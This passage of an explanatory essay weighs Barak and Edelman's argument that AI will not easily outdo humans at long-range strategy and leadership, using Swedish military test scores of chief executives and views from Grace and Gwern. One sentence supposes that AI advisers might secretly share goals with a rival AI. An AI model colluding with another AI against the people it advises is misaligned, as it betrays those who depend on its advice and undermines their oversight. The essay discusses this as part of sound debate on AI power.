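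This reply weakens the comparison with weather forecasts, but it does not show which firm would win. The human chief executive can also revise plans, with advice from an AI that is just as good at judging the next step. The outcome depends mainly on how much the firm loses by having a person decide what to do with that advice. People may ignore good advice or ask the wrong questions, as happened when volunteers used language models to identify medical conditions. They also take longer. If the AI firm makes a decision in an hour that takes the other firm a week of meetings, it can revise its plans far more often.

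One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people cannot match, whereas the essay's argument has to rule out every such strategy. Another pointed out that scientists and engineers also follow plans that take years to produce results. The comparison also assumes that the AI advisers are loyal. If the advisers share goals with the rival AI, the human side has much less help than it thinks.

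Barak and Edelman wrote in their essay that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had worked mainly in games. This is no longer true, because developers now routinely use it to train language models for long tasks such as software projects. But a computer can still check the results of most of these tasks within hours or days, so this progress is in what the essay calls short-term work.

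### The test scores of chief executives

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the results of tests that Swedish men took when they entered military service. The data come from a study of politicians by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees | 0.85 |
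| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |

The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors despite scoring lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, at least three standard deviations above the mean.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) used the same kind of data, on more than a million Swedish men, in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and "non-cognitive ability" (traits such as persistence and emotional stability, which psychologists rated in an interview). But men in other management jobs who had a better combination than he did outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred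 to one.

These scores show that running a large company does not require exceptional cognitive ability, but not that more of it would be useless, because companies also select for experience, contacts, ambition and luck. If companies pick the best-suited man in every thousand, and suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability, the men they pick will score an average of 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly as in the table, even though higher ability makes every candidate more suitable. The correlation is an assumption, but the example shows that we should expect moderate scores if intelligence is one useful quality among several.

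Grace gives other reasons to doubt that intelligence alone brings power. By her rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She says money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and a new AI might have none of them. She adds that the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Gwern draws the opposite lesson from differences between people. He thinks human abilities span a very narrow range in absolute terms, but that these small differences strongly affect who does leading research or becomes rich.

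Both extrapolate from people to minds unlike any in the data. A test score ranks a man against other men and does not measure how close any of them comes to the best possible decision. Barak and Edelman recall that until the 1960s NASA employed people to do calculations that a $10 calculator can now do instantly. A study of those employees might have found that the fastest were only slightly more useful than the rest, but it would not have shown what an electronic computer could do. Nor can we tell from the Swedish scores whether running a company is more like arithmetic, where machines had enormous room to improve on people, or more like tic-tac-toe.
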